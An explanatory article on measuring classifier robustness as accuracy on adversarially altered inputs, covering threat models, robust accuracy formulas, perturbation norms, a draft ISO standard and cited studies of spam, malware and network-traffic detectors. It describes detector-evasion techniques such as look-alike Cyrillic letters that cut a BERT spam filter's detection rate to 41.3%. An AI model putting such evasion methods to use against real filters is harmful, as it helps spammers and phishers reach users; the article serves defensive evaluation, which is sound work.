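# Classifier robustness as accuracy on adverse samples, and how robustness tests guide the choice of defences

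## Why is ordinary test accuracy not enough for a detector?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it might label an email as "spam" or "legitimate", or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Developers usually make a classifier by machine learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts it until its answers mostly match the correct labels for a large collection of inputs. A detector, such as a spam filter or a malware scanner, is a classifier that separates harmful inputs from legitimate ones. Some people try to get harmful inputs past detectors. A spammer who sees that a message was blocked can reword it and send it again, and the new version may get through even though the filter scored very well in testing.

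Robustness is how well a classifier maintains its performance when its inputs change. For detectors, researchers commonly measure it as accuracy on inputs that someone has altered to deceive the classifier, and operators can use the results to choose among defences. This measure supplements the ordinary test, which uses unaltered inputs.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A simple spam filter gives every word a weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and flags the message if the total exceeds the threshold. Some online services show the score to their users. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested two that score text messages. Spam Hunter scores them from 0 to 10,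 and its vendor recommends treating anything above 6 as spam. OOPSpam scores them from 0 to 6, and its vendor recommends treating anything above 3 as spam.

Setting a detector's threshold means choosing which errors to accept. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) used 2,412 legitimate emails from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails that the list had received. When they treated a false alarm as ten times as bad as a missed spam, their filter missed 94 spam emails and flagged 2 legitimate ones. When they treated it as a thousand times as bad, the threshold rose, and the filter missed 165 spam emails and flagged 1 legitimate one.

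Three rates summarise an ordinary test. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. A small text-message filter in *Evasion Attacks* (2026) flagged 66 of the 71 spam messages in its test set, a detection rate of 93.0%, and 2 of the 487 legitimate messages, a false alarm rate of 0.4%. It therefore labelled 551 of the 558 messages correctly, a clean accuracy of 98.7%.

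Accuracy looks better than detection here because most of the messages are legitimate. A filter that flagged nothing would score 87.3% on the same messages. Detectors with opposite faults can also have similar accuracy. In the tests by Salman and colleagues, OOPSpam reached 64.0% accuracy and another service, Plino, 60.2%. OOPSpam caught only 31% of the spam but almost never raised a false alarm, while Plino caught 83% of the spam but flagged 65% of the legitimate messages. A single accuracy figure therefore describes a detector poorly even when no one is trying to evade it. Reporting the detection and false-alarm rates solves that problem, but does not show how the detector performs against an opponent.

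### What an ordinary test assumes

In an ordinary test, developers train a detector on part of their labelled data and count its errors on the rest. The error count is a sample estimate, and it predicts performance in service if the inputs there come from the same source as the sample. Statisticians call this the i.i.d. assumption, meaning that training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) treat good performance under this assumption as necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since it gives no guidance about inputs from other sources.

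A spammer has good reason to send messages that differ from the typical spam in a filter's test set. Suppose a filter misses 1% of the spam in that set. If spammers kept writing as before, about 1% of their messages would get through. But a spammer who finds out what the missed messages have in common can write every message that way. The filter's accuracy on typical spam is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the spam that will arrive, because the filter's weaknesses now determine what people send. Dalvi and colleagues noted that earlier learning methods for changing data allowed the data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier.

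Their experiment shows how large the effect can be. It tested a word-weight filter against a simulated spammer who knew all the weights and could add up to 20 words to a message but could not remove anything. The spammer's best strategy is to add the words with the most strongly "legitimate" weights, one at a time, until the message's total falls below the threshold.

| Test | Spam caught (of 481) | False alarms (of 2,412) | Accuracy |
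|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered spam | 387 (80.5%) | 2 | 96.7% |
| Up to 20 words added to each spam | 0 | 2 | 83.3% |
| For comparison: a filter that flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 83.4% |

Under attack, the filter went from catching four in five spam emails to catching none, and became marginally worse than having no filter. Accuracy over the whole set fell by only 13 points, because most of the set was legitimate mail, which the attack did not alter. Overall accuracy therefore understates the damage an attack does to a detector when most of the test set is unaltered.

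Ordinary testing also fails to tell good candidates from bad ones. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in a journal in 2014, compared eight spam filters that combined two training methods with four vocabulary sizes. They trained each filter on 10,000 emails and tested it on the next 10,000 in time order. The eight performed almost identically on unaltered mail, so a developer would have had little basis for choosing between them. The researchers then simulated a spammer who could insert "good" words and disguise "bad" ones by misspelling them. Every spam email passed after 30 to 50 words were changed, depending on the filter, and this difference in robustness was not visible in the results on unaltered mail.

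Both of these simulated spammers knew the filter's exact weights. Few real spammers do, so the results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast. Salman and colleagues assumed a much less informed attacker, who can send messages and see the verdicts but knows nothing about the filter's internals. They trained a filter on top of BERT, a pretrained language model, using messages collected between 2012 and 2024. On 10,000 held-out messages, half of them spam, it reached 99.33% accuracy, with a detection rate of 98.94% and a false alarm rate of 0.30%.

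To check whether such figures merely reflected old data, the researchers ran the filter on 913 scam messages from a separate collection published in 2024, and it caught 910. This is a very good result by the usual standards. They then took spam messages of which the filter caught 99.0% and replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, for instance a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one. The detection rate fell to 41.3%. The message looks the same to a human reader, but the phone stores a different character code for each replaced letter, so the filter no longer receives the words it was trained on.

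The researchers also sent such messages between real phones, and the look-alike letters arrived intact on both Android and iPhone. Three spam-filtering apps that people can install today did no better than the BERT filter. Mezo fell from 89.6% to 41.2%, SMS Shield from 78.5% to 42.7% and VeroSMS from 79.3% to 40.4%. The tests used one SIM card in one country, and other carriers may process characters differently. The exact numbers may therefore not carry over, but the drops are large enough to allow for considerable variation.

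How much accuracy a detector loses depends heavily on which alterations the tester tries. The character substitutions tried in *Evasion Attacks* did not reliably get spam past its filter, and in one case they raised a spam message's spam probability from near 0 to near 1. A weak set of alterations can therefore make a fragile detector look robust.

There is also evidence that real attackers alter their samples to deceive detectors. *VBSF* (2025), which proposes a filter that reads emails as an image, describes spammers who use faint colours and tiny type so that the text a filter processes differs from the text a person notices. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recounts a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among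 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that someone had altered to deceive it. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than the mathematical optimisation common in research. The count leaves out any samples that fooled the detector outright, since it would not have marked those as uncertain.

### Attack, accident and drift

Evasion means altering the inputs to a trained classifier. Poisoning, which means corrupting the data a classifier learns from, is a separate problem with its own tests and defences. Evasion also differs from two kinds of input change that are not malicious.

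Accidental noise, such as typing errors in a message or snow on a traffic sign, can hurt a classifier, but it isn't chosen to cause mistakes. If someone adds 20 random words to a spam email, some raise the spam score and others lower it, so much of the effect cancels out, whereas 20 deliberately chosen words all lower it. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found a large gap on real data between how well classifiers withstand random changes and how well they withstand deliberately chosen ones. The results of Salman and colleagues are consistent with this. When they inserted, deleted or swapped single letters in common spam words, which is roughly what careless typing does, the BERT filter still caught at least 95% of the spam. A tester who tried only typing errors would have called the filter robust and had no warning of attacks that use look-alike letters.

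The other is drift, the gradual change of inputs for reasons unrelated to the detector. For example, legitimate mail this year mentions different products and events from last year's. Developers usually handle drift by retraining on recent data. Biggio and colleagues point out that testing for drift has a different purpose from testing against an opponent. Testers measure how quickly the classifier recovers after drift, whereas they look for an opponent's most damaging attacks before the classifier goes into service, so that developers can prepare for them.

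Retraining a filter does help against a spammer, but the spammer then changes tactics again. Dalvi and colleagues simulated this over many rounds, with the filter adapting in each round to the spammer's latest strategy. Innocent-looking words that the spammer had been adding became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. Once they had vanished from spam, the filter treated them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them. The filter's performance kept swinging between two values. Real spammers are less regular, and real filters use more than words, so the oscillation is probably a product of the simplified game. It seems likely, though, that in general each new version of a filter changes which messages are worth sending.

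### Robustness as accuracy under alteration

Broadly, robustness means that performance holds up when inputs change. Ben Braiek and Khomh argue that assessing it requires first specifying which changes the classifier has to face and how much loss is tolerable. Under their refined definition, a classifier is robust if the specified changes do not push its performance below the permitted level. That level depends on the use. A larger loss is acceptable in a spam filter than in a system that helps doctors reach a diagnosis.

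For a classifier with opponents, the changes that matter are deliberate alterations within stated limits. An adverse sample is an input altered in this way to try to cause an error, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Robustness is defined here as the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly both in their original form and under every allowed alteration. Testers can usually try only some of these alterations, so they report the share of inputs that the classifier labelled correctly under the ones they tried.

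Robustness requires a classifier's answer to be correct and to stay the same under every allowed alteration of the input. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) calls the second property "stability" and notes that a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly stable but useless. Robustness measured this way can never exceed clean accuracy, because an input that the classifier gets wrong before any alteration already counts as a failure.

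Even when robustness counts only correct classifications, a detector can score well without detecting anything. A spam filter that flags nothing classifies every legitimate message correctly, however anyone edits it. On the 558 text messages in *Evasion Attacks*, it would have a robustness of 87.3%, the same as its clean accuracy, while stopping no spam. For a detector, the informative figure is therefore usually its robustness on harmful inputs, read alongside its false alarm rate.

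This definition makes robustness measurable, but it leaves two large questions open. First, which adverse samples should testers include? The BERT filter looks excellent on misspelled words and poor on look-alike letters, and spammers can use both. Second, what should an operator do if the filter that best withstands altered spam also blocks more of the mail that people want?

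## How is robustness calculated as accuracy on adverse samples?

To calculate robustness, a tester needs a classifier, a set of test inputs with known correct labels, and a threat model (a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do). The threat model determines which altered versions of each input the classifier must classify correctly. The tester then counts the inputs for which the classifier gets all of these versions right.

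### Robust accuracy and robust risk

Let $f$ be the classifier, so that $f(x)$ is the label it gives to an input $x$. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the $n$ test inputs and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ their correct labels. For each input $x_i$, let $A(x_i)$ be the set that contains $x_i$ itself and every altered version of it that the threat model allows. Robust accuracy is then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \in A(x_i)\big].$$

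The bracketed term equals 1 if the classifier labels every member of $A(x_i)$ correctly, and 0 otherwise. A spammer needs only one version of a message to get past the filter, so a spam message that the filter catches in 999 of its allowed versions and misses in one counts as a failure.

Robust risk is the complement of robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which at least one allowed version causes an error:

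$$\text{robust risk} = 1 - \text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') \neq y_i\big].$$

The maximum is 1 if any version of the input causes an error and 0 otherwise. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, define adversarial risk as the expected value of this maximum over all the inputs the classifier might receive. A figure from a test set is an estimate of that expected value.

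Both quantities depend on $A$, so a figure such as "63% robust" has no definite meaning unless the attacker and the largest alteration the attacker can make are stated. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, include both in the symbol for robustness.

Research on image classifiers often defines $A$ by a distance. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) let the attacker change each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. One standard network labelled 94.78% of the unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0% because, for every image, some change within the limit produced an error.

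Even if we count only whole steps, one such image has up to $17^{3072}$ allowed versions, and nobody can try them all. Testers instead run attack algorithms, which search for a version that causes an error, and treat an input as robustly classified if the search fails. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where theirs failed. (Their 0% is exact, since a score of zero cannot fall any further.)

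Testers can calculate robustness exactly for some simple classifiers. A decision tree classifies an input by comparing its features with thresholds, and several trees can vote on the label. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees whose thresholds for one feature are 10, 12 and 17. The input has the value 11, and the attacker can move it to anything from 9 to 13. Moving it to 10 or below makes one tree vote wrongly, and moving it above 12 makes another vote wrongly, but no value does both, and the attacker cannot reach 17. At least two trees always vote correctly, so the classifier is robust on this input. Checking three ranges covers all the infinitely many values between 9 and 13. With many trees and many features, the number of combinations can become too large for any known exact method to finish in a reasonable time.

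### A fixed set of samples or the worst case for each input

A simpler test uses a fixed set of adverse samples, made by altering each test input in advance. The tester reports the share of these samples that the classifier labels correctly. This is also accuracy on adverse samples, but it can be much higher than robust accuracy.

Suppose a filter catches 1,000 unaltered spam messages, and a spammer can alter each message with any one of three tricks, each of which gets 100 of the messages through. The filter scores 90% on each trick separately, and 90% on all 3,000 altered messages pooled. If each trick works on a different 100 messages, a spammer who picks the right trick for each message gets 300 through, so robust accuracy is 70%. If all three tricks work on the same 100 messages, robust accuracy is 90%. The pooled score is 90% in both cases, so a tester cannot determine robust accuracy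 from it.

Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed the score on any single kind of allowed alteration. For example, if a spammer can use either typing errors or look-alike letters, the BERT filter that Salman and colleagues tested catches at most 41.3% of the messages, its score on look-alike letters, no matter how well it handles typing errors.

Fixed sets of adverse samples are easy to reuse and give every classifier the same inputs. But samples designed to fool one classifier may not be the ones that cause the most errors in another, so a classifier can score well on a fixed set simply because the samples weren't designed to fool it.

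Averaging over alterations makes more sense when nobody is choosing them. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from medical images, which contain random noise from imperfect equipment. One network might withstand every allowed alteration on 80% of the images but often fail under random noise on the other 20%. Another might withstand 95% of random alterations overall, but withstand every allowed alteration on far fewer images. The first has the higher robust accuracy, but the second would probably misdiagnose fewer patients, because the noise is random rather than chosen to cause errors. For such uses they propose averaging the errors over a stated distribution of random alterations. The worst case is usually more relevant for a spam filter, because spammers look for its weaknesses.

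### Which label should the answer match?

The formulas above compare the classifier's answer on an altered input with the correct label of the original input. Researchers have used other comparisons too. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions of a successful attack:

- Prediction change: the classifier's answer on the altered input differs from its answer on the original.
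- Corrupted instance: the answer on the altered input differs from the original input's true label.
- Error region: the answer on the altered input differs from the altered input's own true label.

The table applies them to a spammer who edits a spam message.

| What happens | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter catches the original but passes the edited version, which is still spam | Success | Success | Success |
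| The filter passes both the original and the edited version, which is still spam | Failure | Success | Success |
| The filter catches the original; the edit removes everything harmful, and the filter passes the result | Success | Success | Failure |
| The filter catches the original; the edit removes everything harmful, but the filter still flags the result | Failure | Failure | Success |

The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree whenever no allowed alteration changes an input's true label. For the prediction-change definition to agree with them, the classifier must also label every original input correctly. Both conditions can be realistic. For example, a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, and a tester can leave out photographs that the classifier already gets wrong.

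When alterations can change the true label, even a perfect classifier can score badly. A perfect spam filter labels every message correctly, edited or not, so its error-region risk is zero. But if the threat model allows edits that turn spam into a harmless message, the filter will correctly pass the edited message, which counts as a successful attack under the other two definitions.

The definitions can also diverge in the opposite direction. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" to a string of random bits only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule depends on 5 bits, while the learned rule requires those 5 and 95 others to be 1. The learned rule almost always answers "no", which is correct for 31 out of 32 random strings, or 96.9%. An attacker who can flip up to 6 bits can set the 5 relevant bits to 1, which changes the true answer to "yes", while the learned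 rule still almost always answers "no". The paper's formulas then give a robust accuracy of 0% under the error-region definition, about 96.9% under the corrupted-instance definition and almost exactly 100% under the prediction-change definition. These numbers are illustrative, but FIND-S, a standard textbook learning algorithm, often learns rules with many superfluous conditions in this setting.

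A detector can fail in a similar way. If someone replaces a link in a legitimate newsletter with a link to a phishing page, the message becomes harmful, but a detector that ignores links will still pass it. Its output is unchanged and matches the original label, so the attack succeeds only under the error-region definition.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for general use. They used it to prove that when inputs are random 10,000-bit strings, an attacker who can flip about 117 bits in each input can cut any classifier's robust accuracy from 99% to 50%. Their proof does not cover images, emails or other data with more structure.

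This definition is hard to apply in practice because it requires the true label of every altered input. Wang and colleagues note that such labels are usually unavailable, and they use the original label instead, as the formulas above do. This seems reasonable if the threat model allows only alterations that preserve the true label. Otherwise, the score will mix the classifier's mistakes with mistakes in the test's labels.

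The prediction-change definition needs no labels because it compares the classifier's predictions on the original and edited inputs. It therefore measures only stability, so a filter that flags nothing gets a perfect score. Stability does not help on inputs that the classifier gets wrong, because a filter that misses a spam message and is stable on it will also miss every edited version.

### A worked example

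Suppose a tester runs two classifiers on the same 1,000 inputs. Classifier A labels 950 correctly when they are unaltered, and 630 of those stay correct under every alteration tried. The attack therefore causes 320 errors, and A had already mislabelled the other 50 inputs. Classifier B labels 700 unaltered inputs correctly, and 600 of those stay correct under attack. The table compares both classifiers with a filter that labels everything "legitimate", assuming that half of the inputs are spam.

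| Measure | Calculation for A | A | B | Always "legitimate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 950 / 1,000 | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy | 630 / 1,000 | 63% | 60% | 50% |
| Robust risk | 370 / 1,000 | 37% | 40% | 50% |
| Performance drop | 95% − 63% | 32 points | 10 points | 0 points |
| Retained share | 630 / 950 | 66.3% | 85.7% | 100% |
| Attack success rate | 320 / 950 | 33.7% | 14.3% | 0% |

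The performance drop is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. The retained share is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, and the attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. With these definitions, the retained share and the attack success rate add up to 100%. Other definitions of attack success give different figures for the same test. Dividing A's 320 new errors by all 1,000 inputs gives 32%, and including the 50 original errors gives 37%. A reported attack success rate therefore needs a stated denominator.

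A has higher clean accuracy and robust accuracy, but B does better on the drop, the retained share and the attack success rate. The useless filter does better than both on those three measures. They show how much of a classifier's accuracy the attack destroys, so a classifier can do well on them because it had little accuracy to begin with.

An operator who wants as many correct labels as possible should prefer A. Suppose a share $q$ of inputs, chosen at random, arrive in their most damaging form, and the rest arrive unaltered. A then labels $95 - 32q$ per cent correctly and B labels $70 - 10q$ per cent correctly, so A is ahead for every $q$ from 0 to 1.

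The drop in accuracy and the share of accuracy retained are both informative about a single classifier. If two classifiers have the same clean accuracy, these measures rank them in the same order as accuracy on adverse samples does. If their clean accuracies differ, the tester should choose the measure before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who favours one classifier could choose a measure on which it wins.

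### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so a different sample would have given a slightly different score. If inputs are independent draws and the measured robust accuracy is $p$, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of test inputs. For A, with $p = 0.63$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the margin is about 3 points, so the interval runs from 60% to 66%. With only 100 inputs the margin would be about 9.5 points, and the interval would run from 53.5% to 72.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs, and a margin of 1 point would take about 9,000.

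If the tester had used separate samples of 1,000 inputs for A and B, the 3-point gap in robust accuracy would have a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Using the same inputs for both, as in the example, can narrow the margin, which then depends on how many inputs only one of the two classifies correctly under attack. If there are fewer than about 230 of these, a 3-point gap is larger than chance would normally produce. A's 25-point lead in clean accuracy is far larger than sampling error with either method.

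*Beyond Robustness* uses a decision tree to illustrate how misleading one test set can be. The tree's robustness is 0.7 on one set and 0.4 on another, although both sets represent the same kind of data. The second score is lower because more inputs in that set happen to lie close to the tree's decision boundaries, where a small alteration can change the label. The paper proposes a stricter measure, resilience, which also requires the tree to be stable on inputs near each test input and is 0.4 on both sets.

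That example is a drawing with few points, and chance alone would rarely produce such a gap between two random samples of 1,000 inputs. In the paper's experiments on public datasets, however, the choice of test set could also affect robustness significantly. Resilience protects against a lucky sample, but it can never exceed robustness, so it may understate how well a classifier would do.

The interval accounts only for chance in which test inputs were sampled, not for attacks the tester failed to try, which can only lower the score. If A's interval is 60% to 66% under a weak attack, A's true robust accuracy could be far below 60%, and testing more inputs would not reveal this.

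The test inputs must also be ones that the developers did not use in training. The same applies to clean accuracy, but the gap between accuracy on training inputs and on new ones can be much larger under attack. Wang and colleagues cite a network for small colour photographs that was trained to resist attacks. Under attack, it reached 97% accuracy on its training images and 47% on new ones.

### The measures in a draft international standard

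The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing a standard for testing neural networks, the type of classifier behind most modern image and language systems. The December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO, 2025), includes several of the measures above. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to its project record, and ISO still listed it as under development afterwards. ISO's bulletin for July (2026) lists neither a final draft nor a published standard, so the details may change.

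In one method in the draft, the assessor measures the network's performance in expected conditions, repeats the measurement in unexpected ones, such as on adverse samples, and calculates the drop. The network counts as robust if the drop is below a threshold. The draft gives no universal threshold but requires the assessor to set one before the assessment, based on the task, the circumstances of use and existing knowledge.

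Setting the threshold in advance stops the assessor from adjusting it to suit the result, but it does not solve the problem with the drop. With a threshold of 15 points, B would pass and A would fail, even though A labels more inputs correctly both with and without an attack. The filter that labels everything "legitimate" would pass at any threshold above zero. ISO treats performance as a separate property on which robustness builds, so an assessor could exclude the useless filter by also requiring a minimum clean accuracy. With a minimum of 60%, B would still pass and A would still fail. An assessor who cares about correct answers under attack would do better to set a minimum for robust accuracy.

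Another method in the draft measures the share of test cases that fail a specific check, again with a threshold set beforehand. The assessor might swap neighbouring letters in a message and see whether the network's answer changes. This checks only stability, so it needs no correct labels and is easy to run on large amounts of data, but the useless filter would also pass.

For deliberate attacks, the draft also suggests measuring the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum alteration. If the assessor searches for the most damaging version of each input, this rate estimates robust risk, and the useless filter no longer scores well because it would misclassify half of the inputs in the example. The suggested attack methods range from a single-step calculation to a repeated search, so two assessors could both follow the draft and report quite different rates for the same network.

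## What makes an input an adverse sample?

Researchers use the term "adversarial example" in two senses, and only the broader one makes accuracy worth measuring. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) includes any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes an altered input only if it lies within a small distance of the original and the classifier gets it wrong. If a tester gathers examples in this narrow sense and runs the same classifier on them, its accuracy will be zero however good it is, because the tester has already discarded every altered input that the classifier got right.

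That is why adverse samples include failed attempts. A successful adverse sample is one that the classifier gets wrong.

### Failed attempts belong in the test set

Suppose a spam filter catches 1,000 unaltered messages, and an attacker alters each of them once. If 150 of the altered messages get through, the filter's accuracy on the adverse samples is 85%. If 600 get through a second filter, its accuracy is 40%. Both filters would score 0% if testers counted only the messages that got through. Testers can easily make this mistake, because many attack programs output an altered input only when they have found one that works, so a test set made from those outputs contains only successes. The denominator has to be the number of inputs that the attack started from.

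Sometimes no search, however long, can find a successful adverse sample. *Phantomware* (2026), a paper on detecting new malware, points out that a detector may flag every harmful variant of a malicious file. A detector cannot do better than that, yet the narrow definition would leave the tester with an empty test set.

The choice of originals also affects the score. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the classifier must have labelled the original correctly. If a tester leaves out the originals that the classifier got wrong, the score is the retained share instead of robust accuracy.

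If a tester builds successful samples against one classifier and runs them on another, the score is no longer automatically zero, but it depends on how much the two classifiers' mistakes overlap. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) built adverse samples against a local classifier and ran them on seven large language models and two conventional detectors of network attacks. On one collection of traffic from internet-connected devices, the samples fooled the language models 7.2 times as often as they fooled LightGBM, a detector made of decision trees. On another collection, they fooled LightGBM 1.43 times as often as the language models. Neither result shows which detector would better withstand a direct attack.

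Such a test suits one kind of attacker, an outsider who can train a substitute on public data but cannot query the real detector. It is weak evidence for any broader claim. Carlini and colleagues point out that a classifier that withstands attackers with full knowledge also withstands less informed ones, but the reverse does not hold.

### Goal, knowledge and capabilities

In a threat model, the attacker's goal may be any error or one particular error. For a malware scanner, the error that usually matters is a malicious program passing as harmless, so the tester alters only malicious files.

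Biggio and colleagues divide what an attacker may know into the training data, the features (the measured properties that the classifier receives), the learning algorithm, the classifier's final parameters, and its feedback, such as verdicts on trial messages. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in security as Kerckhoffs's principle. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it. Random numbers that the classifier draws afresh for each input can qualify, but fixed numbers that it adds to every output do not, because an attacker can find them by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

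These assumptions can determine whether a defence is judged effective. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) found this in the related field of protecting language models against copying.

Capabilities cover which features the attacker can change and by how much. In network traffic, an attacker controls only one end of the connection. Li sorted the 41 features of one standard dataset by how much control the attacker has over them. The attacker sets 20 of them directly, such as the number of bytes sent, and can influence another 9, such as connection rates, only by behaving differently over many connections. The remaining 12, such as the number of bytes that come back, depend on the other machine or on the network. Li's attacks changed only the 20 features that the attacker sets directly.

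An attacker can safely change some features in only one direction. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, give the example of permissions in an Android app. Adding an unused permission to a malicious app doesn't affect what it does, but removing one that the app needs may break it.

The threat model must also define what an alteration has to preserve. A spam message still has to deliver its advertisement, and a malicious file still has to do its damage. McCarthy (2023), in *Methods for Improving Robustness against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, calls this functionality preservation, meaning that altered attack traffic must still work as an attack when the classifier classifies it as normal.

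### Measuring the size of an alteration

Testers often limit alterations with a perturbation budget ε, the largest distance allowed between the original input and the altered one. The distance depends on the norm, which is a rule for turning many separate changes into a single number. If $\delta_j$ is the change in the $j$-th value of the input, the four common norms are

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } \delta_j \neq 0, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|.$$

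The L0 norm, which counts the changed pixels, is not strictly a norm, but researchers call it one. Suppose an image has four pixels, each with a brightness of 100. One attacker changes two of the pixels and produces 103, 100, 96, 100. Another brightens all four to 102.

| Norm | What it measures | 103, 100, 96, 100 | 102, 102, 102, 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of values changed | 2 | 4 |
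| ℓ1 | Sum of the changes | 7 | 8 |
| ℓ2 | Straight-line distance | 5 | 4 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 4 | 2 |

Changing two pixels is a smaller alteration than brightening all four by ℓ0 and ℓ1, but a larger one by ℓ2 and ℓ∞. With a budget of 3 in ℓ∞, the attacker may brighten all four pixels but may not make the two-pixel change. With a budget of 3 in ℓ0, the attacker may make the two-pixel change but may not brighten all four. The budget ε therefore determines which changes are allowed only once the tester names the norm.

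The norm should suit the data. For small photographs, Salvatore and colleagues use an ℓ∞ budget, which lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by up to 8 brightness steps each. The Android detectors in *DeepTrust* use up to 1,461,078 yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. An ℓ∞ budget is useless for these features because switching any one of them is a change of 1. A budget below 1 therefore forbids every change, and a budget of 1 lets the attacker switch everything. Testers instead count the switched features, and the dataset's organisers set the limit at 100.

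### Small distance as a stand-in for the same meaning

Spammers have no reason to keep an altered message within a distance ε of the original, as long as people can still read it. Testers use distance mainly because it settles the correct label. If an altered photograph is close enough to a photograph of a cat, the tester can label it "cat" without asking anyone to look, which helps because an attack algorithm may produce many thousands of such photographs.

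Images with the same meaning can be far apart, and images with different meanings can be close together. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but Gilmer and colleagues note that for most images it produces a large distance in all of these norms. They also show pictures that are the same ℓ2 distance from an original, though some are almost indistinguishable from it and others are obviously different.

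A larger ε does not solve the problem. In one experiment, they tested the strongest known defence for a standard set of handwritten digits, which had survived many attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered only the background, by any amount, and left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone. Anyone could still read the digits, but the defence's robust accuracy was 0%. An even cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to cause an error. An ε large enough to allow the altered backgrounds would also allow pictures of other digits, so no ε could include these alterations and still guarantee the label.

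For text, researchers often replace distance with an automatic similarity score. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) replaced or deleted words in texts to fool misinformation classifiers. Their attack succeeded more than 99% of the time in most tests, and the altered texts scored as close to the originals on the automatic measures. Human judges who read a sample of the altered texts found that 7% had kept their meaning, 63% had changed it, and 30% were nonsense.

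The researchers suspect that the replacement method caused the problem. A language model proposed words that fitted the sentence, but an antonym often fits as well as a synonym does. If swapping one word turns a true claim into a false one, a classifier is right to change its answer, yet the change still counts as a success for the attack. The judges' sample came from a single dataset and almost entirely from attacks on one classifier, so the 7% may not hold elsewhere. But it is low enough that a success rate for word-replacement attacks deserves little trust until people have read some of the altered texts.

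### Rules from real attacks or rules that everyone can share

Gilmer and colleagues argue that the limits on an attacker should come from a real attack on a real system. They surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all assumed the attacker is given a randomly chosen test input and may alter it only within a small ε. They then looked for a product or service whose attackers would need changes that nobody can notice. They found no convincing example, but they did find many attackers with more freedom.

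| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| An alteration that people cannot tell from the original | None found |
| Any alteration that keeps the content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks ordinary | Wearing a disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alerting the guards |
| Any input that carries the required content | Sending spam or malware |
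| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People who watch a pirated boxing match will put up with cropping or a wide border, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes small. A spammer can write a new message from scratch, which leaves no original to measure a distance from. The most popular justification for small alterations is a road sign with subtle changes that fool self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues find even this example weak, because a vandal could knock the sign over instead.

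The attacker's choice of starting input matters as much as the size of the change. Robust accuracy is an average over test inputs that the tester picked. If it is 90%, an attacker who has to get one particular message through will probably fail, but an attacker who can send any of a hundred messages needs only one from the other 10%, and may not have to alter it. In the simplest version, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed increase the classifier's errors on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier.

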